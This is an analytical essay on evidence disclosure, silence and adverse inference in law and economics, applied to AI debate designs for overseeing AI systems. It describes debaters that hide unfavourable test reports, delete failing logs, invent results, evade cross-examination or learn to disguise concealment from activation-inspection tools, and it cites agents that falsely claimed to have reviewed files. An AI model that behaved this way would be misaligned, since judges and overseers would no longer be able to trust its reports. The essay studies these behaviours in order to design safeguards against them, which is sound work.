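Prosecutors have a stronger duty to disclose evidence than the parties to a civil case do. In *Brady v. Maryland* (1963), the prosecution had withheld a statement in which Brady's companion admitted to the killing for which both men faced execution. The Supreme Court held that withholding evidence favourable to the accused violates due process if the evidence is material to guilt or punishment, even if the prosecutor acted in good faith. Brady's lawyer had asked for the companion's statements, but later decisions extended the duty to cases in which the defence makes no request.

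A *Brady* rule for debate would require Alice to volunteer the bad test. Bob would no longer need to know what to ask for, but Alice's reward for winning would give her a reason to withhold it. Prosecutors are supposed to seek justice as well as win, yet even for them the duty depends heavily on somebody eventually finding the evidence they withheld.

The Court took a different approach to lost evidence in *Arizona v. Youngblood* (1988). Police had failed to refrigerate the clothing of a boy who was abducted and assaulted, so the laboratory could not get useful results from it. The Court held that losing potentially useful evidence does not violate due process unless the police acted in bad faith. Larry Youngblood's conviction stood until 2000, when better DNA testing of the remaining material cleared him. The court could not have known what the evidence would show, and it would have been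 wrong to treat the failed tests as evidence against him.

The law sometimes forbids an inference that might be accurate. In *Griffin v. California* (1965), the prosecutor in a murder trial urged jurors to hold Griffin's failure to testify against him, and the judge told them they could consider it. The Supreme Court overturned the conviction because this penalized Griffin for using his constitutional right not to testify. The Court also noted that a defendant might stay silent for reasons other than guilt, including fear that jurors would learn of earlier convictions.

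In *Baxter v. Palmigiano* (1976), by contrast, the Court allowed prison officials to draw an adverse inference from an inmate's silence at a disciplinary hearing. Officials had accused the inmate, Palmigiano, of inciting a disturbance and told him that he could remain silent but that they could count his silence against him. The Court noted that the Constitution does not forbid such inferences in civil cases when a party refuses to answer evidence against it. Palmigiano's silence alone, however, could not have justified punishing him.

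An AI debater has no right to silence, so *Griffin* gives the judge no reason to ignore an informative silence. *Baxter*'s requirement of other evidence would still be useful. Without it, Bob could make twenty unsupported accusations in one turn, knowing that Alice had room to answer only five, and ask the judge to treat her silence on the other fifteen as an admission.

### The EU's presumption of defect

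The European Union's *Directive (EU) 2024/2853 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2024) links discovery and adverse inference more directly than the US rules do. It governs compensation for harm from defective products, and its definition of a product includes software. Articles 9 and 10 set out the following procedure:

1. An injured person sues and presents enough facts and evidence to make the claim plausible.
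2. At that person's request, the court requires the defendant to disclose relevant evidence "at the defendant's disposal". The disclosure must be necessary and proportionate, and the court can take steps to protect trade secrets.
3. If the defendant fails to disclose the evidence, the court presumes that the product was defective.
4. The defendant can rebut the presumption.

Suppose a patient suffers harm after the hospital's AI system approves a dangerous dose. She sues the developer and shows the prescription, the system's approval and a pharmacist's opinion that any competent check would have caught the error. The court orders the developer to disclose its test reports, and the developer refuses. The court then presumes that the system was defective, though the developer can still offer evidence that it wasn't. The patient must still prove that she suffered harm. If the court accepts that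 the system was defective and the harm is of a kind typically consistent with that defect, it will also presume that the defect caused the harm.

The directive does not require the claimant to prove that the developer was trying to deprive her of evidence, which makes it easier to use than Rule 37(e). However, the two rules deal with different situations. A developer that refuses to disclose a report normally knows it is refusing, and the directive's articles contain no separate rule for records the defendant has already destroyed.

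If the developer never tested the system on children's prescriptions, it has no report to disclose and so cannot breach the disclosure rule. That rule alone could therefore reward developers for not running tests that might go badly. The directive reduces this incentive because it also presumes a defect when a claimant shows that the product did not meet a mandatory safety requirement intended to prevent the kind of harm the claimant suffered. If the law required the missing test, not running it could lead a court to presume that the product was defective.

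Article 10 also covers cases that remain excessively difficult to prove even after the defendant has disclosed its evidence, for example because of technical or scientific complexity. In these cases, the court must presume a defect or its effect if the claimant shows that it is likely. The rule eases the burden of persuasion because the evidence needed for full proof may be unavailable or impossible to interpret, not because the defendant is suspected of hiding it.

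Article 11 puts the risk of some defects on the injured person, because a manufacturer can avoid liability by proving that nobody could have discovered the defect with the scientific and technical knowledge available while the product was under its control. Countries can depart from this defence, and Reed Smith's *EU Product Liability Directive* (2026) reports that Finland will continue to exclude it. An inference from a company's silence can't settle whether the company or its customers should pay for a danger that nobody could detect, because that is a choice about who should bear the loss.

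The directive had not begun to apply by 5 December 2026. It covers products placed on the market or put into service after 8 December. The original text said 9 December, but a correction in May changed the date. Earlier products stay under the 1985 directive, which had no equivalent disclosure rule.

EU countries had until 9 December to put the new rules into national law, and many looked likely to miss the deadline. With fewer than four months left, Reed Smith counted three that had finished (Hungary, Croatia and Lithuania), twelve with draft laws, seven at an early stage and five with no known progress. Germany's parliament passed its law in October (Nicolas, 2026, *Neues Produkthaftungsrecht*). Five days before the deadline, Austria still had no government bill in parliament (Januschewsky, 2026, *Neue Produkthaftung*). In a country that misses the deadline, an injured person generally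 cannot rely on the directive itself against a private company, though courts there must interpret existing law in line with it as far as they can.

The amount of evidence claimants receive may also vary by country, because some countries are writing new disclosure rules and others are relying partly on existing procedure. Belgium's government has acknowledged that the directive goes further than the country's current rules on producing documents. Article 9 also allows a court to require a company to present its evidence in an accessible and understandable form, so a developer may have to organise its test data instead of handing over unsorted files.

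### When the company holds nearly all the evidence

The directive's first step, making the claim plausible, could be difficult for someone who has never seen inside the system. US litigation already has this problem. Cen, Ismael and Zheng (2026), in *Barriers to Evidence in AI-Related Cases and the Privatization of Proof*, examined cases about AI and other automated systems and found a recurring Catch-22 in which people challenging a system could not justify their request for evidence without more information, which the company did not have to provide until they had justified the request.

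Cen and colleagues' clearest numbers come from TrueAllele, a program that estimates how strongly a DNA sample points to a suspect. Courts refused to order disclosure of its source code in 21 of the 24 proceedings where access was contested. In a California case, *Chubbs* (2015), the court reasoned that the defence expert already understood the program's method from published articles and patents. Cen and colleagues object that a description of a method fits many possible programs, some of which may contain serious errors.

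In *Pickett* (2021), a New Jersey court ordered access to TrueAllele's source code. The defence cited FST, another program built on the same method. An audit of FST's code had found that it left out weakly informative parts of the DNA, which made guilt look more likely than it should have. This omission did not appear in the published method. The defence had this example only because an earlier court had ordered the release of FST's code, so one successful request made the next easier to justify. The judges in *Pickett* also noticed that TrueAllele's developer had written six of the seven validation studies cited in its favour.

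Getting access does not guarantee usable evidence. In their copyright case against OpenAI, the *New York Times* and other news organisations searched the company's training data on virtual machines that OpenAI had provided. The *Times* had spent more than 150 hours on the work when one machine lost the search programs and results. The newspaper said that OpenAI's engineers had deleted them, and OpenAI blamed the way the plaintiffs had used the machine. Even with proof of fault, the court probably could not have applied Rule 37(e)'s presumption, because somebody could search the same training data again.

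The replacement search looks for particular web addresses and six-word sequences from the articles. It could miss an article that another website had paraphrased or reprinted without the original address. If it finds few matches, the court still won't know whether the search missed others.

Other evidence is lost before anyone asks for it. In the Canadian case *Mehrara* (2024), about a visa refusal, immigration officers had used spreadsheets that were deleted by the end of each day. Routine deletion is no evidence of what a spreadsheet contained, but it leaves the applicant with nothing to inspect. AI companies can create a similar gap by retiring or updating the model that made a disputed decision.

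Cen and colleagues list seven things that companies tend to have and their challengers lack: models, data, documentation, logs, expertise, computing power and infrastructure. A court can order a company to hand over its logs, but the other side may still need specialists and expensive computers to make sense of them. In an earlier draft, Cen and colleagues report a warning by the legal scholar Linda Mullenix that the proportionality limit on discovery can stop rich litigants from outspending poor ones, but can also give wealthy defendants an excuse to withhold evidence as too expensive to produce.

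Under the proposed solution, a court would first ask whether the challenger could prove the case with the company's level of access but not with the access it already has. If so, the court would compare the benefits and risks of the requested access with those of the minimum access needed to reproduce the basis of the claim. The company could then offer an equally useful substitute, such as supervised tests in place of source code.

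The company could even accept an adverse inference in place of access, protecting a valuable secret at the risk of losing the disputed point. This would be fair to the challenger, but the inference could be quite inaccurate. Suppose companies with harmless files take this option 80% of the time to protect trade secrets, and companies with damaging files always take it. A judge who began with a 50% belief that the files were harmless should lower it only to about 44% after seeing a company take the option. The company loses the point because it chose to bear that risk, even though its choice is weak evidence about the files.

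### Inspecting the other debater

The closest equivalent to discovery in AI debate is Irving and colleagues' suggestion that each debater could see the other's internal activations, the numbers a neural network computes while it processes text. Designers could save Alice's activations while she prepares her case and give Bob the record, or give him tools to search it for signs that she had noticed a particular fact. Courts can demand a party's documents but cannot obtain anything like a recording of its thoughts.

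Suppose Alice reads both hospital test reports but mentions only the good one in her opening statement. Her activations might show that she recognised the other report as damaging. Bob could then ask for that report by name, which removes his main difficulty in using the rule of completeness or an adverse inference. He would also be better placed than most people who sue AI companies. If the debaters are copies of the same model, they have equal expertise, and the designers can give them equal computing power.

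Inspection could also help an honest debater. If Alice says she has seen no test on children, and her activations show no sign of one, the judge has some reason to think she isn't hiding a report. The transcript alone would seldom provide such a reason.

But activations can only reveal what Alice has processed. If she never opened the bad report in the developer's files, or somebody deleted it before she read it, Bob will find nothing about it in her activations. Training with activation inspection might even teach her not to open files whose titles look unpromising. A simpler record of which files were available to her and which she opened would show that she had skipped them. Smyth and colleagues used such records to catch agents that had falsely claimed to have reviewed every file.

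Inspection also cannot reveal the result of a test that nobody has run. It might confirm that Alice knows of no result for children, but the judge would still not know how safely the system handles their prescriptions.

Bob must also convince the judge that he has read the activations correctly. If he only reports that Alice was thinking about a bad test, that is another unsupported claim. The judge needs a tool that Bob cannot manipulate and some idea of how often it is wrong.

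Suppose 10% of debaters are concealing something, and the tool flags 90% of them but also 5% of honest debaters. For every 1,000 debaters, it flags 90 who are concealing evidence and 45 who are not. A flag therefore makes concealment about 67% likely, which is a good reason to demand the evidence but not to declare Alice the loser. If training against the tool teaches debaters to disguise their concealment, so that the tool catches only 30% of them, a flag makes concealment just 40% likely. The chance that an unflagged debater is concealing something also rises, from about 1% to nearly 8%.

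For most hidden evidence, giving Bob the same files as Alice would be easier and more reliable than giving him her activations. In the reading-passage experiments, for example, both debaters could see the whole story. Activations are more useful when Alice knows something that no file contains, such as a weakness she noticed while working out her argument.

### Accuracy and deterrence

An adverse inference can help the fact-finder estimate what the missing evidence would have shown, and it can discourage people from withholding evidence. In *Armory* these purposes mostly coincided, since a jeweller with a cheap stone had good reason to produce it. They conflicted in *Residential Funding*, because penalizing carelessness encourages companies to keep better records but may lead a jury to the wrong conclusion about what the lost emails said.

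Deterrence applies fairly literally to AI training, because training directly strengthens behaviour that earns more reward, whereas a company has to learn about a rule and decide to obey it. The size of the penalty still matters, and losing the debate may not be enough to deter a model from withholding evidence.

Suppose a win is worth 1 point, a loss is worth 0, and Alice has an unfavorable test report. If she shows it, she wins 10% of the time. If she hides it, Bob finds it half the time and she loses, but when he doesn't find it, she wins 60% of the time. Hiding the report gives her an average reward of 0.3, compared with 0.1 for showing it, so training will teach her to hide it. Disclosure becomes the better choice only if designers subtract more than 0.4 points each time Bob catches her. If Bob found the report only 10% of the time, the deduction would have to exceed 4.4 points.

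Penalizing Alice whenever she failed to show a complete set of tests could remove the need to rely on Bob, much as the court in *Armory* made the jeweller pay for a stone that nobody had found. This would work well if she always had the tests and could show them. But if nobody had run a test on children, she could avoid the penalty only by refusing to defend the system or by inventing a result. Refusing might be acceptable for a hospital system, but it would be a bad habit to teach a debater in general.

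Accuracy depends on how often good and bad evidence goes missing, which courts usually have to guess. Designers can measure it. They could run the same debater 1,000 times with a passing test log and 1,000 times with a failing one, in debates that are otherwise identical. If it deleted 4% of the passing logs and 31% of the failing ones, a judge who began with a 50% belief that the tests had passed should move to about 11% after a deletion. The designers wouldn't have to decide what a language model "intended" in the sense of Rule 37(e), because the difference between the two rates would show how much the contents of a log affected its deletion. (A model that could recognise these runs as tests might behave differently in them.)

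Training would also change those rates. If the penalty led the debater to delete only 4% of failing logs, the same as for passing ones, a deletion would no longer be evidence of whether the missing log was passing or failing. The designers would still have to penalize deletions, because debaters might start hiding failures again without the penalty.

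## Economic models of selective disclosure and cross-examination

In *Armory*, the court told the jury to assume that the missing jewel was worth as much as it could be. Two economists showed in 1981 that buyers may draw a similar inference against a silent seller without being told to. If a seller who could prove that a product is good says nothing, a rational buyer will suspect that it is bad, so sellers of all but the worst products have a reason to speak. This result is called unravelling.

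### How silence unravels

Suppose Alice has a test report that scores the hospital's prescription system between 0 and 1, and the judge initially considers every score equally likely. Alice can show the report or withhold it, but she cannot change it. She wants the judge's estimate of the score to be as high as possible.

1. If every debater in her position kept the report back, the judge would estimate 0.5, the average score. A debater with a score above 0.5 would do better to show it.
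2. Once those debaters show their reports, a silent debater must have a score below 0.5. The judge now estimates 0.25, so everyone above 0.25 does better to show the report.
3. The estimate for a silent debater falls to 0.125, then to 0.0625, and so on.
4. It settles at 0. Only a debater with the worst possible score loses nothing by staying silent.

Grossman (1981), in *The Informational Role of Warranties and Private Disclosure about Product Quality*, gives the example of a seller who knows how many apples are in a box that can hold 100. If the seller promises at least six on the label, the buyer should conclude that there are exactly six, because a seller with seven would have promised seven. If there is no label, the buyer should conclude that the box is empty. Grossman chose a hard case, a monopolist whose customers have never bought from it before and never will again.

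Milgrom (1981), in *Good News and Bad News*, proves the result for a salesman who has many pieces of data about a product and can conceal any of them but cannot misreport them. The salesman can always show everything, so he never makes a report that leaves the buyer with a lower opinion of the product than the full data would. A rational buyer's opinions are right on average, so they can be too high for some products only if they are too low for others. Since they are never too low, they must always match the opinion the full data would produce.

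Milgrom also considers a buyer who can take in only some of the data, which is closer to a debate with a word limit. The salesman reports his most favourable items, and the buyer assumes everything left out is no better than the worst item shown. Suppose the prescription system took ten separate tests, each equally likely to produce any score from 0 to 100, and Alice has room for three. She shows 90, 85 and 80. A judge who took these as typical would estimate an average of 85 across all ten tests. Milgrom's buyer would assume the other seven scores are below 80 and average about 40, and would therefore estimate an overall average of 53.5.

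### What the argument needs

Alice must be unable to forge a report, and she must lose nothing by showing it. If she lost the equivalent of 0.1 points of score by showing it, perhaps because it contains a trade secret, unravelling would stop at 0.2. A debater with that score would get 0.1 either way, because showing the report yields 0.2 minus the 0.1 loss, and staying silent yields the silent debaters' average, which is then 0.1.

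The judge must also be able to check what a debater shows. Grossman points out that a doctor can easily prove which medical school they attended, but a patient might need four years of medical training to understand the doctor's research on ulcers. A debater whose evidence is too difficult for the judge has a similar problem, so the judge may learn little from the debater's silence about how good the evidence is.

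Grossman suggests a warranty for such cases. A car's quality may be hard to prove, but anyone can see whether it breaks down, so the seller can promise to pay if it does. Buyers then treat an incomplete warranty much as they would treat silence. A debater could similarly stake part of its reward on what happens later. If no test machine can reproduce the load that breaks a payments service, Alice can't show a test log, but she could accept a large penalty if the service fails within a month. This only works if she has some idea whether the patch is sound, because a debater that is merely overconfident would accept the same penalty.

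Finally, the judge must know which side the hidden evidence would favor. Gieczewski and Titova (2026), in *Coalition-Proof Disclosure*, give the example of a centrist incumbent who knows whether a left-wing or a right-wing challenger would suit the country better. Voters think each is equally likely. They would elect the better challenger if they knew which one it was, but they prefer the incumbent while they are unsure. The incumbent would lose office by revealing either answer, so voters can't infer from his silence which challenger is better.

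Older theories of disclosure allow voters to treat the politician's silence as strong evidence for, say, the left-wing challenger, which would force the politician to reveal the truth. Gieczewski and Titova reject that reading because the politician has the same motive to stay silent whether or not the truth favors that challenger. They propose a test that rules it out and leaves silence as the only outcome. An AI judge could make the same mistake by assuming that withheld evidence must hurt the debater's answer, when the debater might lose something by showing the evidence whatever it contained.

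### When Alice may have nothing to show

In Grossman's model, buyers know that the seller has counted the apples. In Milgrom's, the buyer can even verify the statement "I have reported everything I know". Milgrom calls this an extreme assumption and suggests making the amount of data random and impossible to verify, but does not work out what would happen. Ronald Dye worked this out for company managers in 1985, in *Disclosure of Nonproprietary Information*. Investors in Dye's model cannot tell a manager who is hiding bad news from one who has no news, so some bad news stays hidden.

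A simple version uses the same report with a score between 0 and 1. Alice has it with probability q. With probability 1 − q nobody ran the test, and she cannot prove that. Let t be the judge's estimate when she is silent. If she has the report, she shows it when the score is above t and hides it otherwise. A silent debater is therefore either one with no report, for whom the average score would be 0.5, or one hiding a score below t, for whom the average is t/2. The judge's estimate must be the weighted average of the two:

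t = [(1 − q) × 1/2 + qt × t/2] / [(1 − q) + qt]

Multiplying out gives qt² + 2(1 − q)t − (1 − q) = 0, and the positive solution is

t = (√(1 − q) − (1 − q)) / q

| Chance that Alice has a report (q) | Judge's estimate after silence (t) | Debaters who stay silent | Silent debaters who are hiding a report |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0.41 | 71% | 29% |
| 90% | 0.24 | 32% | 68% |
| 99% | 0.09 | 10% | 90% |
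| 100% | 0 | none, except at a score of exactly 0 | – |

Even a small chance that a debater has no report allows others to hide bad ones. If only one debater in a hundred lacks a report, the worst 9% of reports stay hidden. At q = 0.9, about two-thirds of silent debaters are hiding a report, and their scores average 0.12, so the judge's estimate of 0.24 is too high for them. The other third have no report, and their systems average 0.5, but the judge marks them down to 0.24 because of what the others are hiding. The judge can't tell the two groups apart, so no single estimate can be fair to both.

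A reliable record of which tests took place would let the judge tell the two cases apart without seeing the report. If the record shows no test, the judge can go back to 0.5. If it shows a test and Alice doesn't produce the result, unravelling applies in full and the estimate is 0, unless something else, such as a confidentiality rule, explains her silence. A plain list of the tests run is therefore unusually useful to anyone designing a debate, even if the results have to be kept from the judge.

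### Whether people are sceptical enough

Unravelling also depends on the judge thinking through all those steps. *Is No News (Perceived As) Bad News?* (Jin, Luca and Martin, 2021) tested this with a laboratory game in which one player had private information and chose whether to disclose it to another. Players disclosed favourable information and withheld unfavourable information. How much they withheld depended closely on how they expected the other player to react, and those expectations were accurate on average. Many of the players receiving the disclosures were not sceptical enough about undisclosed information, at least without repeated feedback.

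So hiding bad news worked, and the people hiding it knew that it would. Even a few trusting judges can make hiding worthwhile. Suppose everyone knows that Alice has a report, and one judge in five always assumes a hidden score is 0.5 while the others reason correctly. If Alice doesn't know which judge she will get, she gains by hiding any score below about 0.17. If half the judges are trusting, that threshold rises to 0.33, so a third of all reports stay hidden even though half the judges interpret silence correctly.

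Showing judges afterwards what silent debaters were hiding would give them feedback, but this remedy would be risky if every practice case contained a report. Judges would learn to read silence as 0, which is the right answer when q = 1. They would then be far too harsh in a setting where half the debaters have nothing to show and the right answer is 0.41.

### Tests that nobody else can count

When a debater can run its own tests, the judge may also not know how many it ran. Suppose a faulty patch passes a test 20% of the time by luck, and a working patch passes 95% of the time. One passing log from a debater that ran one test should raise the judge's estimate that the patch works from 50% to 83%. But a debater that privately ran ten tests could find at least one passing log for a faulty patch 89% of the time, so the same log should then raise the estimate only to about 53%.

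Dai, Fudenberg and Pei (2026), in *Bayesian Persuasion with Selective Disclosure*, study this problem with drug companies in mind. In their model, a company publicly commits to one trial and reports its result. It may then run more trials in private, up to a maximum that only the company knows, and publish whichever results it likes. They cite a finding that, of 4,209 trials with results due to the US regulator in 2018 and 2019, only about 41% met the one-year deadline.

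The ability to run extra trials does no harm by itself. If doctors know that the maximum is five, the company can run five, publish them all and prove that it has hidden nothing, even if the extra trials are uninformative. The company loses credibility when doctors are sufficiently unsure of the maximum and it would also gain from publishing selectively.

In their example of such a gain, put in terms of a drug, doctors avoid the drug if they think it less than one-third likely to work, prescribe it sometimes between one-third and two-thirds, and prescribe it routinely above that. If a public trial leaves them at 50%, the company is tempted to run a decisive private trial and publish it only if the drug works. If no second trial is published, doctors who suspect this will hold that against the company, even if it never ran one. If the public trial instead leaves doctors at 75%, they already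 prescribe the drug routinely, so the company would gain nothing from a private trial and doctors have no reason to suspect one.

For many such settings, Dai and colleagues prove that the company does worse than it would if it could promise to run no private trials. When doctors are nearly certain of the maximum number of trials, it can do almost as well. The equivalent for a coding agent would be a fixed number of test runs that everyone knows, or a log showing how many were run. Alice could then show all five runs, including any that crashed or were uninformative.

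### An opponent with the same evidence

So far the judge has heard only from Alice. In *Relying on the Information of Interested Parties* (1986), Milgrom and John Roberts examined what happens when informed parties compete. If the parties have all the evidence and want opposite things, even a judge who takes the evidence shown at face value and infers nothing from silence can reach the right decision. Bob gains by showing more whenever the evidence so far makes Alice's system look better than it is, and Alice gains by showing more whenever it makes the system look worse than it is.

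This is a strong argument for debate, because the judge can rely on the opponent's self-interest instead of on scepticism, which people often lack. Debate also helps debaters who have no evidence. If Bob has every report that Alice has, one of them will always want to show it, so when both are silent, the judge can infer that there is no report and return to 0.5.

The benefit shrinks quickly if Bob has less access. Suppose Alice has the report 90% of the time and Bob independently finds it half the time. By the same kind of equation, the judge should read their joint silence as 0.31, only a little better than the 0.24 for Alice alone.

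Two copies of one model don't automatically meet the condition. They learned the same things in training, but the evidence in a debate often comes from somewhere else. If Alice wrote the patch, she may remember an earlier version that crashed. If she ran the tests on a machine that Bob can't access, he won't know about the failures. Being an identical copy doesn't help him supply what Alice left out, so he needs her tools and a record of her earlier work as well as her files. Even then, both copies may overlook the same evidence. If neither thinks to look at prescriptions for children, their silence doesn't mean that no such results exist.

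In *Strategic Disclosure and the Design of Attention*, Cao and Sun (2026) consider two advocates who control separate evidence, so neither can publish what the other withholds. The judge averages what it sees. In their example, a fifth of all observations are 9s and the rest are 4s, so the true average is 5. One advocate wants a high answer and shows only 9s, while the other shows only 4s. If both get equal airtime, the judge's average is 6.5.

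Their remedy assigns each observation a slot in advance, and the slot stays empty if its owner withholds the observation. The advocate who wants a high answer has few 9s, so it fills only a fifth of its slots, while the other advocate fills four-fifths. With a large amount of evidence, the average comes out at 5, even though the judge makes no corrections.

In most debates, including feature debate, a side with few good results can use all its words on them. Slots would prevent this, but someone would have to list the evidence before the debate began, which is easy for a fixed set of tests and much harder for arguments. The result also depends on both sides drawing on the same kind of evidence, since equal shares can give the wrong answer when they don't.

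### Questioning a party about what it withheld

Bob can question Alice even if he has no evidence of his own. *Adversarial disclosure with cross-examination* (Fluet and Lanzi 2026, *Journal of Law, Economics, and Organization*) models questions asked only to find out whether a party withheld evidence. Fluet and Lanzi note that there is little theory or empirical evidence on how cross-examination works.

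In their model, a plaintiff has to persuade an arbitrator. One piece of evidence always exists, and in their worked example it favours the correct side 70% of the time. Half the time there is also a second piece, which is conclusive. Each side decides how much to spend on searching, and a successful search finds all the evidence that exists. A plaintiff who finds a favourable first piece and an unfavourable second one shows only the first. A defendant who has also found the second piece shows it and wins. Otherwise, the arbitrator sees one favourable piece and doesn't know whether a second exists. The example is set up so that the plaintiff then wins if there is no questioning.

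The defendant's lawyer can now question the plaintiff. The questioning is imperfect, so some plaintiffs who hid nothing will fail by appearing to have hidden evidence (false positives), and some who hid evidence will pass. The lawyer decides how aggressive to be and wants as many plaintiffs as possible to fail, but the arbitrator must still take a failure seriously. The lawyer therefore gets more aggressive until a plaintiff who fails is equally likely to deserve to win or lose. The arbitrator settles ties in the defendant's favour.

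Of every 1,000 plaintiffs in the worked example who have shown only the favourable piece and whose opponents have shown nothing, about 828 have nothing else to show and 172 are hiding the second piece. Under questioning, 85% of those hiding evidence fail, but so do 44% of the others, which makes 510 failures in all. Of these 510 plaintiffs, 255 deserve to win and 255 deserve to lose. Without questioning, the arbitrator would find for all 510 and be wrong about the 255 who deserve to lose. With questioning, the arbitrator finds against all 510 and is wrong about the 255 who deserve to win. Questioning therefore makes these errors favour defendants instead of plaintiffs, but doesn't reduce their number.

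Re-examination changes this by letting the plaintiff's own lawyer ask further questions after the cross-examination, including the one a skilful cross-examiner avoids because the answer would explain the earlier testimony. This saves many honest plaintiffs from losing, and also some dishonest ones. The cross-examiner expects re-examination, so only lines of questioning that will hold up under it are worth pursuing. Among 1,000 plaintiffs in the same position, about 123 now lose, of whom 94 deserved to lose and 29 deserved to win. Fluet and Lanzi show that the outcome would be the same if a neutral arbitrator asked the questions.

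In the figures given for two types of questioning, both are equally good by a standard measure at telling honest from dishonest plaintiffs, but under type II it is easier to make a plaintiff look dishonest than honest.

| Procedure | Plaintiff's search succeeds | Defendant's search succeeds | Honest plaintiffs who fail | Concealing plaintiffs who fail | Correct decisions |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
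| No questioning | 86% | 50% | – | – | 76.8% |
| Type I, cross-examination only | 79% | 31% | 44% | 85% | 73.7% |
| Type I, with re-examination | 84% | 41% | 5% | 55% | 77.4% |
| Type II, cross-examination only | 76% | 13% | 65% | 99% | 71.7% |
| Type II, with re-examination | 83% | 38% | 19% | 65% | 76.0% |

Both procedures discourage both sides from looking for evidence. Plaintiffs search less because evidence is less likely to win them the case, and defendants search less because they can attack the plaintiff's evidence instead of finding their own. With cross-examination alone, the reduced search makes decisions worse overall. Re-examination more than offsets this loss under type I but does not fully offset it under type II. The best result is only 0.6 percentage points better than no questioning, and an arbitrator who saw all the evidence would be right 85% of the time. These numbers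 come from a made-up example, so the direction of each effect matters more than its size.

Compulsory disclosure can discourage searching for a similar reason. In the earlier example with q = 0.5, a debater free to hide a bad score expects an estimate of 0.59 if it has a report and 0.41 if it doesn't, so having a report raises the expected estimate by 0.17. If the debater had to show every report, and the judge knew this, it would expect 0.5 either way and have no reason to run the test. Designers can avoid this problem by running the standard tests themselves before the debate.

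The model also suggests a risk in using tools that inspect a debater's activations for signs of concealment. If Bob sets the threshold at which the tool flags Alice, he will choose one that flags her as often as the judge will tolerate, so the judge or the designers should set it instead. In Fluet and Lanzi's main version, the defendant's lawyer cross-examines even when the defendant has found all the evidence and knows that the plaintiff hid nothing. They accept that this would be unethical and possibly illegal, but their conclusions also hold if the lawyer is honest. A debater trained only to win would probably behave like the dishonest lawyer.

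### Questioning a saved copy of the opponent

A witness in court can use earlier questions to adjust later answers. Designers can prevent this with an AI debater by restoring an earlier copy that has not heard those questions. *Writeup*, a 2020 account by Barnes, Christiano and colleagues of experiments at OpenAI, proposed this after people debated physics problems before judges who didn't know the subject. The debaters had to make their points in 250 characters, and dishonest ones kept evading challenges by changing what their words meant.

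One problem concerned an iceberg with a large air bubble inside, floating in a tub. A dishonest debater argued that when the air escapes, the iceberg sinks lower and its displacement increases, so the tub overflows. If "the iceberg" means only the ice, its displacement increases, but that doesn't make the tub overflow. If it means the ice and the air together, an increase in displacement would make the tub overflow, but no increase occurs. The dishonest debater could defend whichever step the honest debater attacked by choosing the meaning that made that step true. Explaining this ambiguity took more space than the honest debater had, and judges found the explanation hard to follow.

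Cross-examination works as follows:

1. Bob picks something that Alice wrote earlier and asks a question about it, in up to 200 characters.
2. The system restores a copy of Alice as she was immediately after writing it.
3. The copy answers in up to 200 characters, without knowing what happened later in the debate.
4. Bob can ask the same question several times, perhaps ten, of separate copies that can't communicate. He chooses which answer to show the judge.

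Bob asks copies of Alice whether "the iceberg" includes the air. The copies don't know which step he plans to attack, so they can't choose the convenient meaning. If they usually say it means only the ice, Bob attacks the step from displacement to overflow. If they usually say it includes the air, he attacks the claim that displacement increases. If they disagree with one another, he shows the judge the contradiction. This in effect forces Alice to settle every detail of her argument before hearing any objection.

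In the idealised mathematical model, cross-examination extends the problems debate can settle from PSPACE to NEXP, a class that includes problems with exponentially long proofs. The proof relies on the two debaters being copies with the same knowledge, so that Bob can predict how Alice's copies will answer. In practice, Barnes and colleagues found the method promising in several examples, but they worried that a debater might learn to evade questions without contradicting itself. They also worried that training might be unstable, since each debater has to be predictable to its own copies but unpredictable to its opponent, which is another copy of the same model.

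Under their rules, if a debate ends because nobody is contesting an objection, the judge should also assume that neither side left out an obvious objection that would probably have succeeded. The researchers were fairly sure this assumption was wrong. A debater with a 10% chance of winning should raise any objection that has a better chance than that, however weak, while an opponent who is well ahead may concede a bad objection to avoid the risk of arguing about it. The meaning of a concession therefore depends on who was winning at the time.

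### Asking a copy about hidden evidence

Barnes and colleagues designed cross-examination to expose ambiguity and did not test it on withheld evidence. It should work quite well against evidence that a debater has invented. Suppose Alice refers to a test log that doesn't exist, and Bob asks ten copies of Alice how many tests it lists and when the last one ran. The copies could all give the same answers if they had a real log to read, but without one they have to make up the details separately and are unlikely to agree.

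Cross-examination should work less well at exposing a real report that Alice hasn't mentioned. If Bob asks whether she has seen any other test of the prescription system, ten copies of her can all say no without coordinating, because the lie has no details to get wrong. Bob can do better if he already suspects something specific, such as a test on children's prescriptions, but a flat denial is still easy to repeat.

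If a copy sometimes admits to having the report, letting Bob choose which answer to show becomes a problem. Suppose a copy that is hiding a report admits it 10% of the time, and a copy without one mistakenly says it has one 3% of the time. If Bob asks ten times and shows the judge only his favorite answer, he gets an apparent admission from 65% of debaters who are hiding a report and from 26% of those who aren't. This is Fluet and Lanzi's false-positive problem again, and their remedy applies. Alice should be able to show the other nine answers, or the judge should see all ten from the start.

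Asking is still worthwhile even if every copy denies having a report, because the denial goes on record. If the report later turns up in the files that the copy had open, Alice can't claim that she thought it irrelevant or that nobody asked. Designers can penalise a plain lie, which is much easier to prove than an intention to mislead by omission. If nobody tested the system on children, an honest copy will give the same answer as a lying one, so the judge would still need the record of opened files to tell them apart.

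## Obfuscated arguments, where nobody can produce the flaw

Cross-examining saved copies helps an honest debater pin down an opponent only if the debater knows what is wrong with the argument, not just that something is wrong. Barnes and Christiano, in *Debate update* (2020), reported that a dishonest debater can often build an argument with a fatal error that neither side can locate. They called this the obfuscated argument problem. Nobody is hiding the error, since it is somewhere in the argument itself.

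### The physics debates

The finding came from the same OpenAI physics debates as cross-examination. The debates began in 2019 with questions from *Thinking Physics*, a book of short, tricky problems that need little mathematics. One debater argued for the right answer and the other for a clearly worse one. Barnes and colleagues wanted judges to choose correctly more than 90% of the time after reading for at most ten minutes. Early free-text debates were unreliable even when clever, motivated judges spent about an hour on them. Some recruited judges were also inattentive, so the team later accepted only people who correctly answered all five questions on a reasoning test and got at least one easy physics problem wrong.

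The researchers then structured the debates in rounds. In each round, a debater supported a position with two to four subclaims, and the opponent objected to some of them. The next round was about one of the disputed points, and this continued until the dispute was narrow enough for the judge to settle. Whoever won the last round won the debate. If a debater could not show a flaw in the opponent's argument, the judge was to assume the argument was correct.

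That rule caused trouble in a debate about how far water squirts from two pipes, in which Barnes played both sides. Barnes was confident that without friction the two jets must reach equally far, because otherwise someone could build a perpetual motion machine. But the dishonest side could use Bernoulli's principle, that faster-flowing fluid has lower pressure, to argue that the pressure was higher in one pipe and its jet would go farther. Barnes was fairly sure this was wrong but could not find the faulty step. The perpetual motion argument might still have persuaded a judge, but the researchers wanted judges to settle one small claim, because weighing two large arguments seemed unlikely to work in subjects the judge didn't understand.

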